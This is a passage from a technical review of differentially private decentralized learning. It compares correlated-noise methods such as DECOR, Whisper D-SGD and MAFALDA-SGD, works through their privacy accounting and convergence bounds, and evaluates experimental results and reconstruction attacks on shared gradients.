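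Here a is the algebraic connectivity, the second-smallest eigenvalue of L. It is n for a fully connected graph, 1 for a star and 2(1 − cos(2π/n)) for a ring.

The proof splits a change in one agent's gradient into two parts. The first part shifts every agent's gradient equally, by Δ/n. The pairwise noise cancels in this direction, so only the independent noise hides the shift, but the shift is small. The second part sums to zero across the agents, and the pairwise noise hides it. On a poorly connected graph, a is small and σ_cor has to be larger.

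On a ring of ten agents with σ_cor = 10Δ, the exact matrix calculation gives these noise levels for one round at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵:

| Method | Independent part per agent | Total noise in a message | Noise in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 3.73Δ | 3.73Δ | 1.18Δ |
| DECOR, against an outsider | 1.25Δ | 14.2Δ | 0.40Δ |
| Trusted server | none | none | 0.37Δ |

For a whole run of T rounds, Allouah and colleagues give a sufficient condition when the graph is connected and ε ≤ ln(1/δ):

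σ_ind² = 32C²T ln(1/δ) / (nε²)

σ_cor² = 32C²T ln(1/δ) / (aε²)

These formulas are conservative. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, they make σ_ind about 2.6 times the value needed when the shared noise is very large. The paper also provides a numerical accountant, which inverts Σ directly. Li and colleagues later applied their f-differential-privacy accounting to DECOR with 16 agents. On logistic regression, this accounting brought the model closer to the optimum, particularly at small ε.

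### Curious neighbours and collusion

A curious agent in DECOR can subtract the noise it shares with its neighbours. To cover this case, the formulas replace n with n − 1 and a with the lowest connectivity that remains after deleting any one agent. The graph must therefore stay connected whichever agent is deleted. A line fails this condition because the agent at one end shares noise only with its neighbour, which can subtract all of that noise.

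The ring of ten agents passes this test. Against one curious agent that reads every message, the noise levels in the table give its neighbours' records an ε of about 1.2. Raising the independent part of the noise from 1.25Δ to 1.5Δ brings ε back to 1.

Collusion weakens privacy more. If agent 1's two neighbours collude, they know all its shared noise, so only its independent noise of 1.25Δ protects it, and ε against them is 3.4. In general, DECOR's guarantee against q colluders requires a graph that stays connected when any q agents are removed, which no ring does for q = 2. Agents that expect collusion need more neighbours, or enough independent noise to protect them without the shared noise.

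### Does DECOR match a trusted server?

Allouah and colleagues prove that DECOR's error has the same order as a trusted server's,

C²d ln(1/δ) / (n²ε²),

where d is the number of parameters. The best possible error under local differential privacy is n times larger. Their result holds for outsiders on any connected graph, and for non-colluding curious agents if removing one agent leaves the graph connected. It assumes that gradients never exceed C, so clipping has no effect, and that the loss satisfies a condition similar to strong convexity. For general non-convex losses, the best possible error is unknown, so they cannot say whether DECOR is optimal there.

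The match also requires a long run, because individual models can be noisier under DECOR at first, even though the *mean* of all the models is more accurate immediately. On a ring with mixing weights of 1/3, an agent averages its own noise with that of two neighbours. The noise shared within this group of three cancels, but each neighbour also shares noise with an agent outside the group. After one averaging step, the agent's model therefore still has shared noise of 0.47σ_cor. With σ_cor = 10Δ, this is 4.7Δ, compared with 2.2Δ under ordinary independent noise.

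The leftover noise matters less as training continues, but σ_cor² also grows with T. With both effects included in the convergence bound, the number of rounds needed before the leftover noise becomes negligible grows roughly as n⁶ on a ring. A ring of 100 would therefore need about a million times as many rounds as a ring of ten, a difference that isn't apparent from the phrase "any connected graph". Real training may need fewer rounds than the bound suggests.

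The experiments used 16 agents on a ring, a grid and a fully connected graph. On MNIST, DECOR came within one percentage point of the trusted-server accuracy on the ring and the grid, while independent noise was almost ten points behind at the smallest ε. These results support the theory for small networks and outside eavesdroppers. The experiments did not calibrate the noise to protect agents from each other, which requires more noise.

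### Cancelling noise without a partner

An earlier method needs no shared seeds. Vlaski and Sayed (2020), in *Graph-Homomorphic Perturbations for Private Decentralized Learning*, let each agent cancel its own noise. Agent i adds v_i to the model it sends to its neighbours and uses a differently perturbed copy in its own average, with noise

−((1 − ω_ii)/ω_ii) v_i.

On a ring with mixing weights of 1/3, agent i sends +v_i to each of its two neighbours and keeps −2v_i. The weighted noise terms sum to (1/3 + 1/3 − 2/3)v_i = 0 across the network, so the noise cancels immediately in the mean model.

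The drawback is that privacy loss grows quickly. The mean carries a record's influence forward from round to round, but none of the noise that hid it. Each new message has to hide the accumulated influence with one round's fresh noise. Vlaski and Sayed use Laplace noise with scale b and assume that gradients never exceed G, which gives

ε = ηG(T² + T)/b

after T rounds with learning rate η. If ten rounds give ε = 1, a hundred rounds give ε = 92. The guarantee also covers only the messages an agent sends. DECOR's independent part remains in the averaged model and protects it, whereas here nothing equivalent remains.

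In a logistic regression experiment with 20 agents, the method was nearly as accurate as training without privacy noise and more accurate than training with independent noise. But Vlaski and Sayed compared the methods at the same noise power, not at the same ε, so the experiment does not show that the method gives a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy.

### Fitting the noise to the mixing weights

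DECOR gives every link the same amount of shared noise and ignores the mixing weights. In *Optimizing Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Learning with Generalized Correlated Noise*, Rodio, Chen and Larsson (2025) instead optimize the whole noise covariance R. They first called their method Whisper D-SGD and later CorN-DSGD.

After one averaging step, the total variance of the noise in all agents' models is the trace of WRWᵀ. Whisper D-SGD chooses R to minimize this variance while keeping every diagonal entry of R⁻¹ below a limit set by the privacy budget. Standard software can solve this convex problem, and did so in the paper for up to 100 agents. Independent noise and DECOR correspond to particular choices of R.

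In the three-agent line from the first section, the extra freedom lets the agents add noise v, −2v and v. Agent 1 then gets 2/3 × v + 1/3 × (−2v) = 0. The noise also cancels exactly for agents 2 and 3, so it can be as large as we like. DECOR cannot use this pattern on its own, because it only shares noise between neighbours, in equal and opposite amounts. Compared with independent noise at the same privacy level against an outsider, the best DECOR noise leaves 18% less total variance after averaging, and the best covariance leaves 24% less.

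Rodio and colleagues tested 20 agents on random graphs with ε from 3 to 40. The agents trained on a quadratic problem, logistic regression and MNIST. Whisper D-SGD improved on DECOR most when the graph was sparse. The two methods performed almost equally when the graph was fully connected, where their noise patterns coincide.

In the basic version, all agents share R and a single seed, so any of them can regenerate everyone's noise and subtract it. The noise therefore protects against outsiders but gives no privacy against a curious participant. Rodio and colleagues describe an extension with several seeds, each known to one group of agents, and a separate privacy constraint for every possible coalition up to a chosen size. Their training experiments consider only outsiders as attackers.

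### One equation for everything an observer sees

DECOR and Whisper D-SGD correlate noise between agents within a round. An agent can also correlate its own noise between rounds, but then the usual composition rules no longer apply, because they require fresh noise each time. The matrix-factorization method of Bellet and colleagues handles both kinds of correlation. It goes as follows:

1. Stack every agent's gradients from every round in a matrix G, with one row per agent and round. Stack the independent Gaussian noise values in a matrix Z.
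2. Write everything the observer sees as AG + BZ. The matrix A describes how gradients enter the messages, and B describes how noise enters them.
3. Remove what the observer already knows. For example, a curious agent can subtract its own gradients, so their columns in A become zero.
4. Find a matrix C with A = BC. The observer's view is then B(CG + Z), which is post-processing of CG + Z.
5. Compute the sensitivity of CG, which is the largest change ‖C(G − G′)‖ that one record can cause over the whole run. If B discards some directions, ignore the changes in those directions.
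6. Give every entry of Z a standard deviation of σ times this sensitivity. The whole run is then (1/σ)-GDP, in the Gaussian measure introduced earlier.

If the noise is independent and an observer sees all messages, A = B and C is the identity matrix. A record used in k rounds then has sensitivity √k Δ, which agrees with Gaussian composition. DECOR also fits this form, with an extra entry in Z for each link and round that one agent adds to its message and the other subtracts.

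### A case with two agents and two rounds

Suppose two agents start from the same public model and average their models with equal weights. If we subtract the starting model from each message and divide by −η, each first-round message is the sender's noised gradient. Each second-round message is the average of those two noised gradients plus the sender's new noised gradient.

Each agent now subtracts half of its first-round noise from its second-round noise. Agent 1 adds z₁ in round 1 and z₃ − ½z₁ in round 2, while agent 2 adds z₂ and then z₄ − ½z₂. The columns below are ordered by round, then by agent within each round.

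| Row | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, round 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Agent 2, round 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Agent 1, round 2 | ½, ½, 1, 0 | 0, ½, 1, 0 | ½, 0, 1, 0 |
| Agent 2, round 2 | ½, ½, 0, 1 | ½, 0, 0, 1 | 0, ½, 0, 1 |

Multiplying B by C gives A. If agent 1 uses a record only in round 1, the sensitivity is Δ times the length of C's first column, which is √(1 + ¼) = 1.12. If the agent uses the record in both rounds and the record shifts the gradient the same way each time, the sensitivity is Δ times the length of the sum of C's first and third columns, which is √(1 + 1.5²) = 1.80.

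The next table shows the noise in the final model at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for the two rounds together, in units of ηΔ.

| | Record used once | Record used in both rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise: sensitivity | Δ | 1.41Δ |
| Correlated noise: sensitivity | 1.12Δ | 1.80Δ |
| Independent noise: final model | 3.73 | 5.27 |
| Correlated noise: final model | 3.30 | 5.32 |

Correlation reduces the final noise by 12% when each record appears once, even though the higher sensitivity requires larger values in Z. The gain disappears when a record appears in both rounds. The best correlation therefore depends on how often agents use the same record and how far apart those uses are.

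### How much tighter the accounting is

Bellet and colleagues first applied the method to an existing algorithm, Muffliato with one averaging step per gradient, and asked what a single curious agent could learn. Their large reductions in computed privacy loss, described in the previous section, came from four kinds of graph:

- random graphs of 100 agents with a 20% chance of a link between any two
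- a graph of friendships among 148 Facebook users
- 271 servers of the video network PeerTube
- marriages between 15 Florentine families

At distances of 1 and 2, the older method had shown no benefit over local differential privacy. The algorithm and its noise were the same, so the improvement comes entirely from the calculation.

The printed formula bounds the sensitivity by a sum over pairs of rounds, but that sum should bound the *squared* sensitivity. For independent noise, the sum equals k, and *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, the source of the bound, gives k as the squared sensitivity. The missing square is harmless when the sum is above 1, but for distant agents the sum can be below 1, and the printed formula then understates the privacy loss.

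The second issue is that the theorem allows gradients to depend on earlier rounds, but the sensitivity calculation covers changes only in the gradients of the agent that owns the record. That is enough when the observer reads every message. For a single curious agent that sees only some of the messages, the results have the same gap as Koskela and Kulkarni's analysis.

### MAFALDA-SGD

MAFALDA-SGD avoids the second problem because it assumes that the observer reads every message. Each agent correlates only its own noise across rounds, so agents don't have to share a seed, and all agents use the same correlation pattern. To design it, Bellet and colleagues searched for the C that minimizes the squared sensitivity times the total noise in all the agents' models over the run.

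The main experiment predicted house prices from 8 features, using 20,640 records and a small neural network on the Facebook graph. Each record was used 20 times, once every 19 rounds. At the same ε, MAFALDA-SGD's test loss over the last 50 rounds was on average 31% lower than the competing private methods' loss. MAFALDA-SGD reached a test loss of 0.75 with half the ε those methods needed. It also had the highest accuracy among the private methods on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset in which each agent held the writing of ten people.

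AntiPGD uses a cruder correlation, subtracting all of the previous round's noise, and it failed on the Facebook graph, where its test loss never fell below 6. Its matrix C has ones everywhere on and below the diagonal, so even a record used only in the first of 380 rounds has a sensitivity of √380 Δ, or about 19.5Δ. This requires more extra noise than the cancellation can make up for.

The comparison with independent noise leaves out random sampling. With 20 known appearances per record, independent noise needs a multiplier of 16.7 for ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵. With Poisson batches at the same average rate, it needs a multiplier of about 3.8, according to the scaling rule. The experiment shows that correlation helps when agents process records in a fixed order, but not whether it beats independent noise with Poisson batches.

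Computing C also takes a lot of time and memory. The time grows as n³T + n²T³ and the memory as n²T². For the 148 agents and 380 rounds of the house-price experiment, n²T² is about 3.2 billion numbers, or 25 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Memory limits determined how many rounds Bellet and colleagues used. For longer runs, they suggest restarting the correlation at intervals. Agents can compute C before training, but whoever does so has to know the whole mixing matrix and how often each record will appear.

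### Seeds and dropouts

DECOR needs a secret seed for every link, which means 100 seeds on a ring of 100 agents and 4,950 on a fully connected graph. Agents exchange them only once, so this adds little communication to a long run. But every pair of neighbours has to coordinate in advance, as *Low-Cost Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Learning* (2024) points out. Its method, Zip-DL, avoids this by having each agent correlate its own noise values and send different ones to its neighbours.

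Pairwise seeds work well for Gaussian noise because the sum of independent Gaussians is Gaussian. *Local Differential Privacy with Correlated Noise Achieves Central-DP Optimal Cost* (Pathegama, Avasarala et al., 2026) proves that users sending values to an untrusted server can also use correlated noise to come arbitrarily close to a trusted server's accuracy when δ = 0. The best noise for δ = 0 generally does not split into an independent part and cancelling pairs, and the paper leaves open how users could generate it securely.

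Dropouts are a more immediate problem. On the ring of ten with σ_cor = 10Δ, suppose one agent disconnects after its neighbours have added the noise they share with it. Two large noise values are then left uncancelled, and the average of the nine remaining gradients has noise of 1.63Δ instead of 0.40Δ. At least for that round, DECOR does worse than the method it improves on, since nine agents with independent noise would have 1.24Δ.

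Vithana and colleagues note that DECOR does not account for dropouts. In their server-based method, users set the size and correlation of the noise for the largest number of dropouts they expect. If up to p of n users may drop out, the squared error is on the order of p/n times the error with independent noise. When users plan for more dropouts, they correlate the noise less, so they lose some of the benefit of cancellation even if nobody drops out.

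Sabater, Ben Mokhtar and Ramon (2025), in *Dropout-Robust Mechanisms for Differentially Private and Fully Decentralized Mean Estimation*, propose another protocol, INCA, for averaging private values over a graph. Each agent sends its value into the network in small noisy portions and cancels its own noise as it goes, so an agent that drops out leaves only a limited amount of uncancelled noise behind. INCA relies on the observer missing some messages, and Sabater and colleagues prove that it can fail if agents keep the same neighbours and the observer continually watches at least two honest agents. DECOR's shared seeds protect against an outsider who reads every message on a fixed graph, but they make each agent's noise depend on its neighbours staying online.

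## What the noise costs in accuracy

In a large model, the noise vector can be many times longer than the gradient it is added to. Training can still make progress because the noise points in a new random direction every round and partly cancels out. Over T rounds, a steady gradient moves the model a distance proportional to T, while independent noise moves it a distance proportional to √T.

### From the noise scale to the convergence bound

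*DP-CSGP* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) traces the noise through a convergence proof. In each round, the mean of the agents' models moves by −η times the average of their noised gradients. The n noise vectors are independent, so their average has an expected squared length of dσ²/n. The noise in the mean model therefore shrinks with more agents and grows with more parameters.

Suppose the loss is L-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. The noise in one round then raises the expected loss by at most Lη²dσ²/(2n), while the gradient part of the step lowers it. Adding this up over T rounds gives

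average of ‖∇f‖² ≤ 2F/(ηT) + ηL(4G² + dσ²)/n + c·nη²L²(G² + dσ²)/(1 − λ)².

The left side is the average squared length of the true gradient, which is small when training is close to a point where the loss stops falling. It does not translate directly into test accuracy. F is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, and c combines constants that depend on the graph. The proof assumes that no raw gradient is longer than G, so the bound does not account for clipping bias.

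The factor d is a worst case, because it comes from assuming that the loss has the maximum curvature, L, in every direction. If the loss is nearly flat in most directions, noise in those directions does little harm.

The last term comes from disagreement between agents. An agent's noise enters its own model first and takes many rounds to spread when the spectral gap 1 − λ is small. If ten agents on a ring use mixing weights of 1/3 and add fresh noise every round, the noise alone eventually gives each model a variance of 0.75η²σ² per coordinate around the mean. On a ring of 100, this variance is 11.9η²σ², about 16 times as large. The factor 1/(1 − λ)² in the bound becomes more than 9,000 times as large, because the bound applies the decay rate of the slowest-fading pattern to all disagreement.

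The graph plays a different role in Fan and colleagues' bound for PRDO, where the learning rate is proportional to 1 − √λ, so agents on a poorly connected graph take smaller steps. On their ten-agent ring, the smaller steps make the optimization term about 20 times larger than on a fully connected graph, while the noise term changes by less than 1%.

### Why more rounds stop helping

Longer training reduces the error when the noise scale σ is fixed, but under a fixed privacy budget σ has to grow as √T, where T is the number of rounds. Over the run, the noise then moves the model by an amount proportional to σ√T, and therefore to T, just like the gradient's contribution. Extra rounds no longer average the noise away, because each round gets a smaller share of the same privacy budget.

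Zhu, Huang and colleagues, in *PrivSGP-VR* (2024), use this to choose the number of rounds. Their method works on directed graphs that change over time. Each agent stores the latest gradient of every record and uses the stored values to reduce the randomness from sampling. With η = √(n/T), the error bound has the form

a/√T + b√T,

where b is proportional to d log(1/δ)/(J²ε²) and J is the number of records each agent holds. The bound is smallest at T = a/b, where the two terms are equal. Running r times as many rounds multiplies it by (√r + 1/√r)/2.

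Zhu and colleagues tested the prediction with 16 agents training ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. They set ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for the whole run and recalculated the noise for each value of T. The right column follows from the formula above.

| Rounds | Error bound relative to its minimum |
|---|---|
| 500 | 1.45 |
| 1,125 | 1.13 |
| 3,120 (predicted best) | 1.00 |
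| 6,250 | 1.06 |
| 12,500 | 1.25 |

Of the five run lengths tested, 3,120 rounds gave the lowest training loss and the highest test accuracy. This is evidence that a best run length exists, but the bound is so flat near its minimum that five tests are too few to locate the optimum precisely.

In another experiment, each time the number of agents doubled, from 8 up to 64, the number of rounds needed for a similar result halved. The noise variance stayed at 0.03, but privacy weakened. Splitting the same images among twice as many agents halves J, so √T/J rises by a factor of √2 even with half as many rounds. By the paper's noise formula, ε rises by the same factor.

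### What the rate means

With the best number of rounds, the bounds for PrivSGP-VR and DP-CSGP both become, up to constants,

√(d log(1/δ)) / (√n · J · ε).

Doubling each agent's records or doubling ε halves the bound. Halving it by adding agents requires four times as many agents, each with J records. If the total number of records stays fixed, splitting them among n agents increases the bound in proportion to √n, because each agent has fewer records to offset its noise.

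The papers compare this rate with the rates of server-based methods in which each client adds its own noise. A trusted server that collects all nJ records and adds noise once can do better. Its rate is the single-agent formula with J replaced by nJ.

| Setting | Bound, up to constants |
|---|---|
| One agent training alone | √(d log(1/δ)) / (Jε) |
| n agents, each adding independent noise | √(d log(1/δ)) / (√n Jε) |
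| Trusted server adding noise once | √(d log(1/δ)) / (nJε) |

With 16 agents, the trusted server's bound is four times smaller. Correlated noise can remove much of this difference. The bound is "tight" in the sense that it matches the rate for server-based methods with client noise. This is a weaker result than a proof that no algorithm can do better.

DP-CSGP reaches this rate while compressing messages. Each agent sends a compressed version of the difference between its current model and the copy its neighbours already hold, and carries the compression error into later rounds. Compression is post-processing, so it needs no extra noise. In the experiments, DP-CSGP reached accuracy similar to that of an uncompressed method while sending fewer bits. However, the theorem covers only compression in which agents drop at most 2% of coordinates at random, even on the best graph, whereas agents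 in the ResNet-18 experiments dropped a quarter or more.

### A gap in the privacy condition

Both algorithms draw one record per round, and both privacy theorems require ε < c₁T/J² for an unspecified constant c₁. In the 16-agent experiment, each agent held 3,125 images, so T/J² is about 0.0003. A target of ε = 3 satisfies the condition only if c₁ is above 9,000.

If the constant c₂ in the noise formula is 1, the noise multiplier in that experiment is about 0.02. Noise this weak barely hides a record in a round that uses it, and about 63% of the records are used in at least one round. In PrivSGP-VR, the average of the stored gradients also brings every record into every round, so random sampling cannot hide it.

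The recommended number of rounds does not fix this. For DP-CSGP, substituting it into the condition gives

ε > (c₂²/c₁) · d log(1/δ).

For ResNet-18 at δ = 10⁻⁴, the right side is about 100 million times c₂²/c₁.

The rate still holds if every agent uses all its records in every round. One record then changes the average gradient by at most C/J, and Gaussian composition gives σ = C√T/(Jμ) for any privacy level μ. The noise scales with T and J as before, without a sampling condition, but each round takes J times as many gradient computations.

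The rate is still a poor guide to the accuracy of a large network, because practical training of such networks falls far outside the range where the bound is useful. In the DP-CSGP experiment on CIFAR-10, ten agents hold 5,000 images each, with ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁴. For these settings and c₂ = 1, the recommended training length under the theorem is about two rounds, and the theorem requires each agent to hold about a million records.

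### Measured accuracy

The table shows test accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 with ten agents. "Plain" means private decentralized SGD without the method's additions, run in the same set of experiments.

| Method | Stated ε | Fully connected | Bipartite | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDSL | 1 | 75.8 | 72.5 | 57.3 |
| Plain, PDSL experiments | 1 | 48.5 | 46.1 | 40.3 |
| DPDL | 4 | 69.5 | 64.0 | 60.2 |
| Plain, DPDL experiments | 4 | 49.5 | 48.9 | 49.6 |
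| PRDO | 4 | – | – | 53.4 |
| Plain, PRDO experiments | 4 | – | – | 47.8 |

Wang and colleagues trained a small network with two convolutional layers and plotted 200 rounds with batches of 250. They divided the images unevenly by class, using a Dirichlet distribution with concentration 0.25 (a lower concentration makes the agents' data differ more). PDSL also set its weights using 2,000 images from the official test set. They do not say whether they excluded those images when measuring final accuracy. If they did not, a fifth of the images used to measure accuracy also influenced training.

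Yuan and colleagues also used a network with two convolutional layers and a concentration of 0.25, and averaged 20 runs. They kept the dataset size fixed as they added agents, which allows a rough check of the √n effect. On a fully connected graph at ε = 2, accuracy fell from 67.2% with 10 agents to 63.4% with 20 and 55.6% with 30. At ε = 8, it stayed at about 70%. This fits the idea that splitting a dataset hurts accuracy most when the noise is large, but DPDL's noise bound is flawed, so it is hard to know how much noise the runs used.

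Fan and colleagues trained a deeper network, with six convolutional layers, for 9,500 rounds at a concentration of 0.1. At ε = 4, Exact Diffusion, the part of PRDO that corrects the bias from differences between agents' data, reached 53.0% on its own, which accounts for 5.1 of the 5.5 points PRDO gained over plain private SGD. The recursive gradient estimate added the other 0.4 points. That difference may be chance, because the reported figures are averages over five late checkpoints and don't include variation between independent runs.

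Increasing ε from 4 to 8 raised PRDO's accuracy by only one percentage point, to 54.4%, although the noise multiplier fell from 2.46 to 1.48. Something other than privacy noise probably limits accuracy in this setup, such as clipping bias, the uneven data or the network.

### Why the scores do not form a ranking

The ε for PDSL covers one round, while the ε for the other two methods covers the whole run. PDSL appears to beat DPDL on a fully connected graph with a quarter of the ε, but this difference means the two ε values aren't directly comparable.

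| | PDSL | DPDL | PRDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε covers | one round | whole run | whole run |
| Adjacency used for the noise | replace a record | replace a record | add or remove a record |
| Observer | not specified | interceptor, but the proof pools neighbours' noise | reads every message, or takes part |
| Noise calculation | bound has no finite solution | bound understates the sampling rate | numerical accountant |

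A per-round ε does not by itself determine the ε for the whole run. In the earlier 200-round example, which used every record in every round, noise set by the classical rule for ε = 1 per round gave a total ε of about 16. If the agent instead draws secret Poisson batches of 250 from 5,000 records, the total is about 0.5. A run can therefore be much less private or somewhat more private than its per-round ε suggests. We can't tell which of these totals applies to PDSL, because its actual noise is unknown.

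Differences in adjacency matter less, changing ε by roughly a factor of two. The networks, data splits and run lengths also differ, so the scores would not be directly comparable even with identical privacy.

Measuring each method's gain over plain private SGD removes some of these differences. On a ring, PDSL gains 17.0 points, DPDL 10.6 and PRDO 5.5. But the comparison is fair only if a method and its baseline have the same privacy. If the experiments used the same noise per message, PDSL and DPDL had weaker protection against an eavesdropper than their baselines, because they send each neighbour a separate cross-gradient. The PRDO comparison is fairer because Fan and colleagues used the same accountant, sampling rate and noise multiplier for every method.

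### Why dense graphs score better

PDSL scored 18.5 points higher on the fully connected graph than on the ring. This looks surprising because its noise bound requires about five times as much noise on the fully connected graph, even in the best case.

Averaging removes much of the extra noise that dense graphs require. An agent that releases n gradients needs √n times the noise, but it also receives n noised gradients, and averaging them divides the noise by √n. With equal weights, these effects cancel, so the average gradient is no noisier on a dense graph. The unnecessary factor of n + 1 in PDSL's bound prevents this cancellation, but the experiments can't have followed that bound as written.

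A dense graph also gives each agent more data to learn from. In every round, an agent on the fully connected graph receives gradients from all ten datasets, while an agent on the ring receives them from three, which may contain few images of some classes.

DPDL's results suggest that noise is not the main reason for the difference between graphs. DPDL was 9.8 points more accurate on the fully connected graph than on the ring at ε = 2, 9.3 points at ε = 4 and 8.8 points at ε = 8. If noise caused most of the difference, the gap should shrink much more as ε rises.

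The experiments also don't separate the effect of the graph from that of the step size. PDSL's combined gradient is a weighted average multiplied by ten on the fully connected graph and by three on the ring. Wang and colleagues used the same learning rate on both, so steps on the fully connected graph were up to 3.3 times as large as those on the ring. The learning rate was also the same on both graphs for DPDL, although with ten agents its noised gradients have a total weight of 3.2 on the fully connected graph and 0.52 on the ring. A fairer test would tune the learning rate separately for each graph.

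Plain private SGD did 8.2 points better on the fully connected graph than on the ring in the PDSL experiments, but equally well on both graphs in the DPDL experiments, which ran for longer. The results may differ because agents on a ring learn more slowly at first and then catch up.

### What attack tests can establish

Besides the momentum attacks described earlier, Yuan and colleagues tried to reconstruct training images from the cross-gradients that DPDL agents send to their neighbours. The attacker searches for images whose gradient matches an intercepted cross-gradient, and the researchers compare the result with the true images.

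On a ring of ten agents, after 800 rounds, noise lowered the structural similarity score of the reconstructed images from 0.196 to 0.049 on MNIST and from 0.089 to 0.025 on CIFAR-10. The mean squared error on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.90 to 2.47. In the example images, the attacks produced recognizable objects when training used no noise, and the reconstructions became more detailed later in training. With noise, the attacks failed to recover useful images at any stage shown.

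These results show that the noise stopped this particular attack, but they put no upper limit on what a better attack could learn. A privacy proof limits what any attack can learn, but only for the observer, adjacency rule and sampling method it assumes. If the proof contains an error, a failed attack doesn't make it valid.

Reconstructing an image is also harder than the task differential privacy guards against. Suppose a model has 62,500 parameters, and an agent adds noise of 0.1C per coordinate to the sum of its clipped gradients. The noise vector is about 25C long, while one record contributes a vector at most C long, so an attacker trying to recover an unknown image from that contribution sees mostly noise.

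Now suppose the attacker already knows a record and wants to find out whether the agent used it. In the worst case, the attacker also knows the rest of the batch and can subtract its contribution, then measure only along the known record's gradient, where the noise has standard deviation 0.1C. If that gradient has length C, its presence shifts the result by ten standard deviations. Noise that ruins a reconstructed image can therefore still leave the attacker almost certain whether the record was in the batch.

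A membership test of this kind can check a stated ε directly. At ε = 4 and a 1% false-alarm rate, the definition limits detection to about 55%, so an attack that reliably detected 60% of records at that rate would disprove the stated ε. The tests on DPDL measured only how closely the images matched, so they cannot confirm or refute its stated ε.
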